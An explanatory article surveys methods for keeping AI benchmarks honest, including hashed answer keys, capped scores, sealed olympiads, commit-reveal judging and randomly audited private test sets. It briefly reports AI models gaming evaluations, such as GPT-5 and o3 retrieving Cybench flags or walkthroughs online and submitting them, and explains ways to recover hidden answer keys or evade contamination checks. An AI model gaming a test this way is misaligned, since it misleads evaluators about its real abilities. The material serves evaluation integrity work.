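A search that takes 35 days on one core would take 13 hours on a 64-core server. At an assumed cloud price of four cents per core-hour, the full search would cost $33, and on average the attacker would find the word halfway through. A thousand such questions would cost up to $33,000, because each needs its own search. That might deter a hobbyist, but not an AI company or a government.

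A slower hash function slows attackers and honest users in the same proportion, because testing a model still takes one hash per question and guessing an answer still takes up to 50,000. Only increasing the number of plausible guesses slows attackers alone, which is why Bricman advises asking for obscure answers.

An attacker can use a language model to shorten the search by hashing the most likely answers first, which Bricman calls likelihood prioritisation. If a model is right on 5% of independent attempts, 60 attempts will include the right answer about 95% of the time. Checking them takes at most an hour on one core, and the matching hash identifies the right one. A developer could recover much of an answer key this way and train on it. The attack has become stronger since 2023 because better models rank the right answer higher.

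Long, arbitrary strings are harder to guess. In Cybench, the answer to each computer-security challenge is a secret string called a flag. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that all 14 models it analyzed had tried to guess the flag on at least one of the 40 challenges, and none had succeeded. Such challenges would suit a hashmark well, because solving one yields an exact answer that is hard to guess.

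A secret salt, as in an ordinary commitment, would stop guessing. *Password Storage* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, calls such a secret a pepper and requires websites to store it separately from the hashes. But without the pepper, a developer couldn't hash a model's replies either. Every reply would have to go to the auditor, who could limit the number of guesses but would have to be trusted to mark the replies correctly. The benchmark would become an ordinary private leaderboard, and the hashes would only show later that the auditor had not changed the answers.

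### Other weaknesses of hashmarks

A developer who checks a model privately proves nothing to anyone else. Bricman acknowledges that a company could claim a perfect score without running the test, or hide a dangerously high score. Bricman suggests that cryptographic proofs might one day certify scores, but they would not stop a model from concealing what it knows.

Someone could also use the hashes to train a model to give the dangerous answers. Bricman argues that this would be difficult because a hash doesn't show how close a wrong answer is, and each check is slow. The first reason looks weaker now that developers routinely train models with rewards that depend only on whether an answer is right. The second no longer applies once the trainer has recovered an answer, because checking later outputs against it takes almost no computation.

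The questions may reveal which topics experts find dangerous, and hiding the answers may attract people who would otherwise have ignored them. Bricman considers adding many harmless questions as false leads, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If 10% of the questions are dangerous, a model could score 90% without answering any of them correctly, or 10% by answering only those correctly.

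### A ceiling on honest scores

Because leaks can happen, CapBencher is designed to make them visible. Its developers presented it at a 2025 workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference, as *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?*, and then at the main conference in 2026. *CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) explains the method and the experiments.

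The benchmark's creator rewrites each question so that it has several correct answers, picks one at random and publishes only that one. For example, a question whose answer is 18 might ask the model to solve the problem, then add or subtract 1 at random. Both 17 and 19 are correct, but the published file lists only one, say 19. A model that solves the problem still has to guess which answer is listed, so it will match the file half the time. For multiple-choice questions, the creator treats the options as a circle and publishes one of the two neighbours of the right option.

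If each question has *L* equally likely answers, no honest model can expect to score more than 1/*L*. With two answers and 200 questions, a perfect solver should match 100 on average, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × ½ × ½) = 7.07

A score of 60% means 120 matches, which is 20 matches, or 2.8 standard deviations, above the cap. A perfect solver that had not seen the answer key would score that high only about 0.3% of the time.

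Ishida and colleagues flag a model when honest solving would have less than a 5% chance of producing a score at least that high. In this example, the threshold is 113 matches. Among 100 perfect, honest models, about four would reach 113 by luck, so a leaderboard that tests many strong models needs a stricter threshold.

Capping makes scores less precise. On questions with open answers, a model that solves 80% should score about 40%, and doubling the capped score gives an estimate of the model's real accuracy. Doubling the score also doubles its random error. Ishida and colleagues calculate that the standard deviation of the estimate rises from 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark, and from 0.3 to 1.2 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Regaining the lost precision would take about six times as many questions for GSM8K and 16 times as many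 for MMLU. Model rankings stayed stable in their comparisons, but capping would make it harder to distinguish two models that are only a point apart.

When a multiple-choice question has four options arranged in a circle, A and C have the same neighbours, B and D. A model that wrongly believes the answer is C will therefore do as well as one that knows it is A. A correction can allow for this if mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options, but it will mislead if they cluster on the option opposite the correct one.

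### Testing the alarm

To test the method, Ishida and colleagues deliberately contaminated Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models by training them further on capped benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and programming. They then tested each model on the same questions. The models' scores rose above the cap and stayed there as training continued. Larger models generally crossed the cap after fewer passes through the data.

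The contamination test also worked across languages. Models trained on leaked English questions scored suspiciously well on translated versions, and the test found statistically significant contamination in experiments covering six languages, including Japanese and Thai. A search of the training data for exact copies of the translated questions would have missed this.

Another experiment imitated a private leaderboard that reports only total scores. Three models scored between 39.9% and 41.0% on a version of GSM8K capped at 50%. An automated search combined their weights in different ways, tested each combination and used the score to choose the next. It eventually produced a model that scored 56.5%, above the cap by a statistically significant margin, though the search had no access to individual answers. An organiser who saw this could rerun the model on the original, uncapped questions.

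Ishida and colleagues report that their method outperformed several older detectors, including searches for canary strings (unique markers that benchmark creators place in their files) and Min-K%, which examines the probabilities a model assigns to a text. CapBencher needs only the final score, so it also works on closed models. *Do Coding Agents Deceive Us?* extends the idea to programming tasks with randomised tests. It also uses the cap during training to discourage models from exploiting shortcuts.

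The contamination experiments trained models on the leaked answers until they had memorised them, which favours the method. A real leak might involve only a few copies. In the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, a few copies barely raised scores, so such a leak would be unlikely to push a model over the cap.

### Contamination below the cap

A model can gain a great deal from leaked answers without scoring above the cap. Suppose a weak model can solve 20% of the questions without leaked answers and has memorised the published answers to 40% of them. It matches the published answers on all the memorised questions and on about 10% of the others, for a total score of 46%, which is below the cap. The usual doubling, which recovers an uncontaminated model's true accuracy, gives this model an estimated accuracy of 92%, more than four times its real ability.

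Stronger models start closer to the cap, so memorising fewer answers is enough to flag them. But on the 200-question test, a model that can solve 80% of the questions without having seen the answers would still have to memorise more than a quarter of the published answers before its expected score reached 113 matches.

Ishida and colleagues propose catching such cases with a trusted auditor who has limited access to the true answers. The creator could also draw a second set of random answers and keep it secret. The weak model would score 46% on the published set but only about 26% on the secret one, because its memorised answers would match the secret ones only half the time. A model that had not memorised the published answers should score about the same on both.

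Outsiders also have to trust the creator's random draw. A creator who already had a rival model's replies could repeat the draw 1,000 times and publish the set that matched them best. If the rival had solved every problem, it would score about 61% on that set, enough to make it look contaminated. Using a public randomness beacon alone would prevent this, but it would also reveal the answers, because anyone could see whether the creator had added or subtracted 1. The creator could instead commit to the true answers and a secret number, combine that number with a later beacon value to make the draw, and reveal everything when the benchmark is retired.

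### When other people publish the solutions

As Jacovi and colleagues objected in 2023, withholding the answer key does not stop other people from solving public questions. A developer might even pay people to answer them for its training data without realising that the questions came from a benchmark. Encrypting the questions makes this less likely, though people who decrypt them may still discuss them online.

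Once a correct solution is online, a hashmark no longer protects that question and doesn't show whether a model has trained on it. It can even make matters worse, because anyone can hash the competing solutions on a forum and compare them with the published hash to see which is right.

CapBencher also fails to detect this case, because it detects knowledge of the published random answers, not of the true ones. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the problems on its own and then learns the true answers to the rest from a forum. Its capped score rises from 20% to 50%, the same as that of a model that can solve every problem.

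A dishonest developer could exploit this without a forum. It could generate many solutions to each problem, keep those whose answer is exactly 1 away from the published number, and train on them. A wrong solution would rarely be exactly 1 away by chance, so most of the solutions it kept would probably be right. Ishida and colleagues tested a simpler attack: they gave models the published answer and the randomisation rule, then asked for the original answer. The extra information did not help in most cases, and it helped less when more answers were possible.

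Models that can search the web may find solutions during the test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, treat this as a separate kind of contamination that no control on training data can prevent. They argue that evaluators have to check for it in every run, because a benchmark that is safe offline may be compromised online.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with medical questions. A search agent from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark based on medical entrance exams. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another benchmark, MedQA. The effect on overall scores was much smaller, at most 4%, partly because the agents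 could already answer many of the questions. These benchmarks had public answer keys, so the figures probably overstate the risk for a new benchmark that withholds its answers.

Security competitions are a closer comparison, since participants often post their own solutions afterwards. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge by finding a flag or walkthrough online, and one in which o3 did. Hashing the flags would not have prevented these cases. In one, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the flag's format and submitted what it found.

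CapBencher would catch an agent that looked up enough of the published random answers to push its score above the cap, but not one that found the true solutions. To prevent or detect this, evaluators would have to block web access or read the agent's searches, and neither would help if the model had already trained on the solutions. Keeping the questions private until the model is frozen would prevent such training, but it would also mean giving up the open testing that both schemes were designed to allow.

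## The LLM Olympiad proposal: freezing models and rules before a sealed test

Cruz and Aji, of the AI university MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, proposed the LLM Olympiad in March 2026 as an occasional exam alongside ordinary benchmarks. It would give up open testing so that nobody could train on the questions. As in a school olympiad, entrants would know the rules in advance but not the problems. They would also not know the types of task, whereas existing competitions with hidden test data usually announce the task months ahead.

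The event would run in five steps:

1. The organisers publish a rulebook that covers input and output formats, limits on time and tools, and scoring.
2. Researchers propose tasks. A small committee selects and edits them, encrypts them together with the scoring code, and publishes a hash of the encrypted file.
3. Teams freeze their models before anyone outside the committee sees a task.
4. The organisers run every model through one harness.
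5. The organisers publish the scores, followed within a few weeks by the tasks, scoring code and harness, so that others can repeat the test.

A team could still build many private variants and enter its favourite, as Meta could after testing 27 variants on Chatbot Arena. But it would have to choose using its own tests, so it could not benefit from lucky scores on the sealed test. This protection depends on limiting each team to one entry.

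The organisers should also publish a hash of the key, as with First Proof's encrypted answers, so that the file in step 2 can decrypt to only one set of tasks.

### Competitions that came close

Cruz and Aji reported no trial of their plan, and nobody appears to have held an LLM Olympiad since. Two competitions have used several parts of the plan.

The K Prize, a programming contest, froze the models before its test existed. Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, announced that 616 teams had entered and that the organisers would start collecting the test problems. They used only problems that people reported on GitHub after the deadline. The winner solved 7.5% of them, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*.

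Collecting the questions after the models are frozen leaves nothing to leak while teams are preparing. In Cruz and Aji's timetable, by contrast, the committee would hold the finished tasks for four to six weeks before the models were frozen. The drawback of collecting questions afterwards is that the organisers already have the models when they choose the questions. They can commit in advance to a rule for choosing questions, but not to the specific questions.

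The closest event to an LLM Olympiad is a contest that used the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, described in *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026). In that olympiad, students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. The AI contest ran for a month and closed on 26 July, the day the students' event began. The organisers ran each entry offline on one modest graphics card, with a 30-minute limit.

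Teams could not see the problems, but they could submit up to ten entries a day. After each entry, they received a score on 8 of the 14 tasks that made up the problems, and the final ranking included those 8 tasks. The 46 teams made 731 submissions, so they had many chances to adjust their entries based on the scores. First Proof was stricter in October, when it allowed each system one attempt per problem.

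### What the rulebook has to settle

Organisers can still change a score in many ways after the model and the questions are frozen. The table lists the main ones, and several of its example rules come from Cruz and Aji's illustrative rulebook.

| Choice | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Prompts | One template for every model, with any worked examples in a fixed order |
| Decoding (how the model picks each next word) | Always take the most likely word |
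| Tools | At most three searches per question, in a collection that the organisers supply |
| Compute | 30 seconds and 1,000 characters of output per question |
| Retries | One, and only after a network or server failure |
| Number of runs | One if decoding is deterministic, otherwise the mean of five |
| Exclusions | Drop a question only if two reviewers who have not seen the scores find it faulty |
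| Aggregation | Average within each task, then across tasks |
| Judges | A named model version and prompt, with the entrants' names removed |
| Corrections | Publish the fault, fix it and rerun every entry |

The linguistics contest shows how much the first few rows matter. The organisers' best baseline scored 9.4 out of 100. The winning team scored 19.8 with the same model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-14B, by changing how it ran the model and handled the output. One improvement was turning off a default setting that discourages repeated text, which is common in the languages involved.

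Rules that look neutral can also favour some methods. Asking a model to reason step by step lowered scores by about 1.6 points on average. Sánchez and colleagues explain that this was partly because the reasoning used up the 30 minutes. Asking for answers in JSON, a structured data format, lowered scores by 4.7 points. Cruz and Aji's example rulebook requires JSON, so an olympiad run that way would partly measure how well models handle the format.

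The averaging method can decide the winner. Suppose one task has 500 questions and another has 100. Model X gets 80% on the first and 40% on the second, while model Y gets 70% and 60%. If every question counts equally, X wins by 73.3% to 68.3%. If both tasks count equally, Y wins by 65% to 60%. Either method is defensible, so the organisers have to choose before they see the scores.

Organisers who score a test in stages also need a rule for when to stop. *GauntletScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking factual claims, planned four checkpoints and set conditions for giving up at each. The software would not start if anyone had altered that plan. The researchers had not yet seen the third result when they decided to run all four stages, and the final score covers every claim in the test, so they could not have stopped early because the score looked good.

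### Correcting a test after the freeze

A rule against all changes would preserve a test's mistakes, such as those Epoch AI found in FrontierMath. Mistakes can also hide differences between models. Cruz and Aji cite GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version.

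Cruz and Aji would therefore allow corrections, provided the organisers disclose the fault and rerun every entry. If the organisers rescored only the team that complained, no other team would benefit from the correction.

Even a full rerun can be unfair if the organisers check only the questions that teams complain about. Suppose a test's answer key is wrong on ten questions. Models A and B each answered six of these correctly, including two that both got right, but were marked wrong. If only A's team complains and the organisers fix the six questions it lists, the rerun gives A six more points and B only two. Checking the whole answer key would give each model six more.

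If the fault is in the scoring, the organisers can rescore saved answers without running the models again. Gozel (2026) did this in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, a study of programs written to win approval from a model judge, a language model that marks other models' work. After the experiment, Gozel found that two hidden tests required behaviour that the task descriptions did not mention.

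Gozel replayed all 1,642 saved programs against each hidden test separately. Removing the unjustified tests did not change the number of wrong programs that had scored highly. In one run, however, it lowered the average correctness on one task from 0.68 to 0.52, because every program had passed the removed test. Gozel disclosed both figures.

A fault in the prompt is harder to fix because the models have to answer again. If a model runs on its company's servers, the company may have seen the questions by then.

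Rules written in advance can also be wrong. Gozel's preset rule for choosing tasks excluded all four candidates. Gozel called the rule a design error, and ran and reported all four anyway. Readers may disagree with that decision, but they can see that Gozel made it after the rule had failed.

### Reading the test data once

Researchers can apply the same discipline to their own experiments. Wang and Du (2026), in *FLMNet*, describe a tool they used in October 2026 to test models that predict whether people will click on an advertisement. It works as follows:

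1. The researchers commit to a list of every model file they will test, with an MD5 checksum (an older kind of hash) for each. They also commit to the comparison they will make and how they will interpret each possible result.
2. The tool measures each model again on validation data, which the researchers use during development. It rejects the model if the score differs from the recorded one by more than two millionths.
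3. It writes a receipt for each model, then computes the test scores.
4. It will not overwrite a receipt or run again after an interruption, and the researchers report every model on the list.

On most of the datasets, Wang and Du compared their model with the strongest rival over several pairs of training runs. Their rule was to claim a lead only if the average difference exceeded both a preset minimum and twice its standard error. On one advertising dataset, the threshold was 0.00014 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their model led by 0.00061.

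On another dataset, one of six model files was not ready when the researchers committed to the list. They judged the result on the other five and tested the sixth later under a supplementary list. They included the sixth in their main results but not in the original judgement.

Wang and Du acknowledge that the tool enforces a single reading of the test data only within one output folder, so it would not detect an earlier reading into another folder. It also cannot undo earlier exposure. For one dataset, they had redrawn the split between validation and test data, and they had already used a third of the new test set to choose models. They disclosed this, retrained every model and repeated their search for the best settings.

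The MD5 checksums catch accidents, such as a damaged file or the wrong version of a model, because the chance that two different files will accidentally share a 128-bit value is negligible. But people can create such pairs deliberately. In 2007, Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published an MD5 value and presented it as a sealed prediction of the next year's US presidential election. They had prepared documents naming different winners, all with that value, and could reveal whichever turned out to be right. Their page, *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, admits that this was cheating. *PlayStation 3 predicts next US president* (de Weger, 2007) adds that any two executable files can be given matching values.

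A dishonest researcher could also give two models the same MD5 value by adding specially computed data to parts of the files that the software ignores. The researcher would list that value, secretly test both models and submit the better one. Both files would have to exist before the commitment, because nobody has a practical way to match an ordinary file's MD5 value afterwards. The validation check would be another obstacle, but the researcher runs the tool and could alter it.

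There is no sign that Wang and Du did anything of the kind, and switching to SHA-256 would remove the weakness with almost no effort. *ICare-DT* (2026), which forecasts the condition of intensive care patients, used SHA-256 to commit to predictions instead of models. It hashed every prediction file before creating the correct answers for the test, then checked the hashes before scoring. If anyone had changed a forecast after seeing the answers, the file would no longer have matched its hash.

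### Fixing a judge's score before naming the author

Questions without a single right answer need a judge, who may favour answers that carry a familiar name. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, tested this by having seven models judge three models' answers to 58 questions. Each judge scored the answers once without names and once with them. No model judged its own answers, which left 18 pairs of judge and answering model.

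The evidence of bias was weak. Llama 3.3 70B rated GPT OSS 120B higher by 1.56 points on political questions when it was shown the author, with a p-value of 0.0033. But with 18 comparisons in a category, about one should fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, and one did on factual questions. A standard correction for 18 comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.0028, which the Llama result narrowly misses. Pardasani and Singh call the study a pilot and say it needs larger samples.

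Pardasani and Singh propose a commit-and-reveal procedure that would let outsiders check when the judge fixed its score. The judge scores an anonymous answer, and its software publishes a salted hash of the score on a public ledger. Once the author's name is public, the software reveals the score and salt, and a program on the ledger checks them against the hash before recording the score. They demonstrated this on Anvil, a test ledger that developers run on their own computers, so the demonstration had no independent timestamp.

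On a public ledger, the procedure would prove that the score existed before the official announcement of the model's name, but not that the judge was unaware of the name. Whoever runs the judge could put the name in its prompt, or run it ten times and commit to the score they prefer. Pardasani and Singh also note that a judge might recognise a model by its writing style. Fixing the judge's prompt and number of runs in advance would help with the first two problems, but only if someone trustworthy ran the judge. In that case, ordinary anonymous marking might be enough, as it was for the linguistics olympiad's jury.

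Gozel tested a different kind of commitment, in which the judge solves the problem before it sees the answer it will mark. On one programming task, this cut the number of wrong programs that scored highly from 90 and 93 out of 96, in two runs, to zero in both. On another task, the judge's own solution was wrong, and the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. Organisers can check for such errors beforehand by having the judge attempt the tasks, which cost Gozel about 15 pence.

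Hiding too much from a judge can also make its judgements worse. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026), the judge first extracted evidence from two answers, and the software hashed that evidence. The judge then had to choose between the answers using only the extracted evidence. According to the paper's subtitle, this degraded its judgements.

### Frozen weights and version promises

Organisers can freeze a model completely if they have its weights. They hash the files, run the model on their own machines and log every setting. If the weights are public, anyone can later repeat the test.

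Organisers cannot do this with a closed model, so Cruz and Aji would require the company to name a version and promise not to change it during the test. They acknowledge that organisers still could not tell whether the service secretly sends questions to another model or uses forbidden tools.

The LLM Olympiad proposal suggests asking some questions twice to detect changes to the model. In its example, a model converts 3/4 to 75% the first time and 0.75% the second. But a model that answers with some randomness will be inconsistent even if it hasn't been changed. Suppose the organisers repeat 50 questions, and the company switches to a model that is 10 percentage points better between the two rounds. The second round should contain about five more correct answers. If randomness alone would change 10 of the 50 results between right and wrong, the total would typically vary by about three (√10),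 so a rise of five would not stand out. Repeating questions also can't detect a switch made before the first question.

Closed services can also prevent organisers from following their own rules. Gozel's plan was to set the judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 did not accept the setting, so Gozel had to use the default.

Cruz and Aji would therefore rank closed models separately and label those results as less certain, but this leaves the strongest models out of the ranking with the best evidence. When Sánchez and colleagues tested larger models on the linguistics problems, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75.1 and the best open-weight model scored 45.2. One possible remedy is to use secure enclaves, which let outsiders verify the software running in a protected part of a processor. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum,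 2026) explored this approach.

### Few tasks and trusted organisers

Cruz and Aji suggest starting with 5 to 10 tasks of 100 to 500 questions each. Even with thousands of questions, having so few tasks would make the ranking uncertain. Suppose one model's lead over another varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. Over five tasks, the average lead has a standard error of 10/√5, or 4.5 points, even if each task has unlimited questions. Ten tasks would reduce this to 3.2 points. They also recommend covering different abilities and publishing the score for each task, which would at least show whether a lead came from only one or two tasks.

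Repeating the same test can also change the result. In the linguistics contest, the first- and fifth-placed teams submitted scripts that differed only in spacing, yet they scored 19.8 and 16.7. Another run could easily have reordered the top five.

The organisers must also keep the tasks secret, which the published hash cannot guarantee. Cruz and Aji would bar task authors from entering the same round and assign the rules, tasks, harness and report to separate groups. They concede that good task authors may be hard to recruit for an unproven event that requires secrecy and offers no guaranteed reward.

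The linguistics contest had an advantage here because the olympiad already had to keep its problems from the students. Members of its jury and problem committee uploaded the problems themselves, and neither the entrants nor the other organisers saw them.

Releasing the tasks afterwards would help outsiders find accidental leaks, because they could search the web for earlier copies. A private leak to one team would be harder to find. A team that averaged 50% on nine tasks and scored 100% on the tenth would look suspicious, but it could avoid this by deliberately getting some of the leaked questions wrong.

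## NoCherry: letting public randomness choose which private test items are shown

The LLM Olympiad would publish its tasks within a few weeks, so outsiders could soon check them for mistakes. The owner of a benchmark that has to stay secret for years can only show a sample of the questions, and an owner who picks the sample can leave out the faulty ones. Cruz and Aji add that people who can't see a closed benchmark's tasks also struggle to work out why a score changed.

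The NoCherry protocol uses a randomness beacon, a public source of unpredictable numbers, to pick a sample of test items. The owner first commits to every item in the benchmark, and a beacon value released a few seconds later determines which items the owner has to show. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff published the protocol in November 2026 in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*.

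### What a random sample can reveal

Faulty test items are common. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 42.2% in tests of safety and alignment.

A fairly small random sample can reveal that a large share of a benchmark's tasks are faulty. *SALUS* (2026) reviewed 200 randomly chosen tasks from the 1,534 in one part of BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 68 (34%). The margin of error for a sample this size is about six percentage points, so the error rate across all 1,534 tasks was probably between 28% and 40%. BIRD's team updated the benchmark in November 2025 and left 47 of the 68 faulty tasks unchanged.

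Owners can badly underestimate the number of errors in their own tests. Before its 2026 review of FrontierMath, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, and it used 10% as a conservative estimate in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the final figure was 42%.

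Outsiders had little chance of noticing the errors, because Epoch has made only 12 problems public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. If it had published 12 of the original 350 problems, chosen at random, about five would have been faulty on average, and the chance of drawing no faulty problems would have been about 1 in 800. Specialists would still have had to recognise the errors, which is hard when a problem takes hours to solve.

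### Dice, ballots and beacons

Election officials audit large private collections of paper ballots by checking the reported result against a random sample, a method called a risk-limiting audit. Texas began its first risk-limiting audit in November 2026, and 16 states already use the method (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*).

Colorado's election audits, like NoCherry, commit to a list before drawing the random seed. Counties that compare individual ballots with the machines' records must upload a list of their stored ballots, called a manifest, and its hash by the tenth day after an election. Officials draw the seed on the thirteenth day (Colorado Secretary of State, *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*, 2025). If a county rearranged its list after that, the list would no longer match the uploaded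 hash.

Officials generate the seed by rolling 20 ten-sided dice in public. In November 2025 the result was 54023377576816319259 (Colorado Secretary of State, *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*, 2025). Software turns the seed into a list of ballots to examine. Georgia also rolled 20 dice to start its audits in November 2026 (WSB-TV, *Georgia election 2026*, 2026). In Orange County, California, observers can reproduce the sample from the seed, the manifest and a published program (Orange County Registrar of Voters, *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*).

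Dice persuade mainly the people who watch them land. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* gives a recipe that anyone can check from a distance:

1. Publish a statement *S* that describes the procedure exactly and names a future time.
2. Take the beacon's value *R* for that time and compute *Z* = Hash(*S* ‖ *R*).
3. Carry out the procedure, using *Z* as the seed for every random choice.

To guard against a dishonest beacon operator, NIST also suggests that the statement include a commitment to a secret number. The author combines this number with *R* to make the seed and reveals the number afterwards, so the operator can't predict the result. This wouldn't help if the operator were working with the author, who knows the secret.

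### PeerBench

In their NeurIPS position paper *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) proposed using public randomness to audit AI tests. They compared current benchmarks unfavourably with school and professional exams, which are supervised and whose questions are regularly replaced. Their prototype, PeerBench, lets many people contribute secret tests to one platform.

A contributor writes a test and a program to score it, then commits to both. Each registered model answers the test once. At least three randomly assigned reviewers rate the test's quality from −1 to 2, and the rating helps determine how much it counts towards the models' scores:

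weight = max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation/100))

Contributors earn reputation from earlier tests and from proof of expertise. A contributor with a reputation of 200 gets a weight of 0.6 for a test that reviewers rated 0. A newcomer with no reputation gets 0.7 for a test rated 1, so the formula gives rather a lot of weight to established contributors. Wohnig and colleagues offer the formula only as an example.

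While a test is in use, reviewers see small portions of it and check them against the commitment and the models' recorded answers. A public source of randomness determines the portions, so the contributor can't prepare for the inspection. Once the test is retired, the platform publishes the whole test, along with the answers and reviews. Contributors may also have to put down a deposit, which they lose if they cheat.

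Wohnig and colleagues recognised that the fairest comparison would give every model the same unseen questions at the same time and then discard them. This would require a constant supply of new tests and make companies wait for the next one. The prototype prioritises scoring new models immediately, so a company's new model may face questions that its previous model has already answered.

The position paper only outlined the random inspection. Glinka and Wolff, who worked on both papers, developed it with Karamuk into NoCherry.

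### From commitment to opened items

Suppose the owner of a 1,000-question benchmark agrees to open 10% of it. NoCherry works as follows:

1. **Hash the items.** The owner computes the SHA-256 hash *h*ᵢ of each item, then combines it with a random 32-byte salt *s*ᵢ to get *c*ᵢ = SHA-256(tag ‖ *s*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ). The tag is a fixed label.
2. **Sign the commitment.** The owner signs a file that contains all 1,000 values of *c*ᵢ in order, the share to open, the selection method and the name of the audit. The file also gives a current round of the drand beacon, called the anchor. The hash of the signed contents, *h*ᴄ, identifies the commitment.
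3. **Register it.** The owner sends the commitment to several independent servers. They record when it arrived and refuse it if it came too late. The servers never receive the questions.
4. **Draw the sample.** Drand issues a value every three seconds. The value two rounds after the anchor determines which 100 items the owner must open.
5. **Collect receipts.** Each server returns a signed receipt with the commitment, its arrival time, the beacon value and the list of selected items.
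6. **Open the items.** The owner publishes the 100 items and their salts. It can show other items too, but it has to label them as voluntary.

Anyone can then check the result without contacting the servers. The checker verifies the signatures and the beacon value, confirms that the commitment arrived before that value was due, and recomputes the selection. Finally, the checker hashes each opened item and compares the hash with the original list.

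Missing items count as failures. Otherwise an owner could open 99 good questions and claim to have lost the hundredth. Karamuk and colleagues note that financial audit standards treat records in much the same way when the auditor can't examine them.

The salts were added after an earlier draft, NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Service Specification*, which called for publishing plain hashes of the items. A company could have used these hashes to find the test questions in its training data and then remove them or concentrate on them.

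### Turning one number into a sample

NoCherry has two methods of selection. Batch mode opens an exact number of items. It first computes a seed from the beacon value ρ and the commitment hash:

σ = HMAC-SHA256ᵨ(tag ‖ *h*ᴄ)

HMAC hashes a message together with a key, which here is the beacon value. The software uses the seed to generate random numbers, which it uses to shuffle the list. For example, the owner might have to open two of five items, A to E. If the first number points to position 5, E and A swap, giving E B C D A. The second number can point to any position from 2 to 5. If it points to 5 again, A and B swap, giving E A C D B, and the owner opens the first two items, E and A.

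The random numbers run from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, a range that doesn't divide evenly into 1,000 positions, so some positions would come up very slightly more often than others. To avoid this, the software discards any draw that lands on one of the few leftover values and draws again.

Per-item mode tests each item separately, so the number opened varies. It hashes *h*ᴄ and *c*ᵢ with the beacon value, treats the result as a fraction between 0 and 1, and opens the item if the fraction is below the agreed share. In a worked example from the earlier draft, with a 10% share, one item got 0.085 and had to be opened, while another got 0.625 and stayed secret.

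The seed needs both the commitment hash and the beacon value. If the seed depended only on the commitment, the owner could work out the sample before registering, then change a salt and try again until they got a sample they liked. The beacon value prevents this because the owner doesn't know it when registering.

If the seed depended only on the beacon value, every list of the same length would have the same positions opened in a given round. The earlier draft had this weakness in batch mode. Suppose an owner splits 10,000 items, 10 of them bad, into ten lists of 1,000, puts one bad item at position 37 of each, and registers all ten for the same round. With 10% of each list opened, there is a 90% chance that position 37 stays closed in every list. Adding the commitment hash to the seed gives each list its own draw, which reduces that chance to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

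### The odds of finding a bad item

Let *n* be the number of items in the benchmark, *k* the number of bad ones and *m* the number the owner opens. In batch mode, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad item is

*P* = 1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. In per-item mode, with each item having probability *p* of selection, it is

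*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Take 1,000 items, 10 of them bad, with 100 opened. The first bad item stays closed with probability 900/1,000. If it does, the second stays closed with probability 899/999, and so on to 891/991 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives 0.35, so the owner escapes about a third of the time. Karamuk and colleagues calculated the chance of catching at least one bad item in several cases:

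| Items in benchmark | Items opened | 1 bad item | 5 bad items | 10 bad items | 50 bad items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 23% | 42% | 97% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 42% | 67% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 41% | 65% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 41% | 65% | 99.5% |

A small sample will usually expose a benchmark with many faulty items, but it can easily miss the faults when there are only a few. In the audit of 168 benchmarks, an average of 25.7% of items were faulty. At that rate, opening ten items from a set of 1,000 would reveal at least one faulty item about 95% of the time. If only 10 of the 1,000 were faulty, you would have to open 258 to have the same chance.

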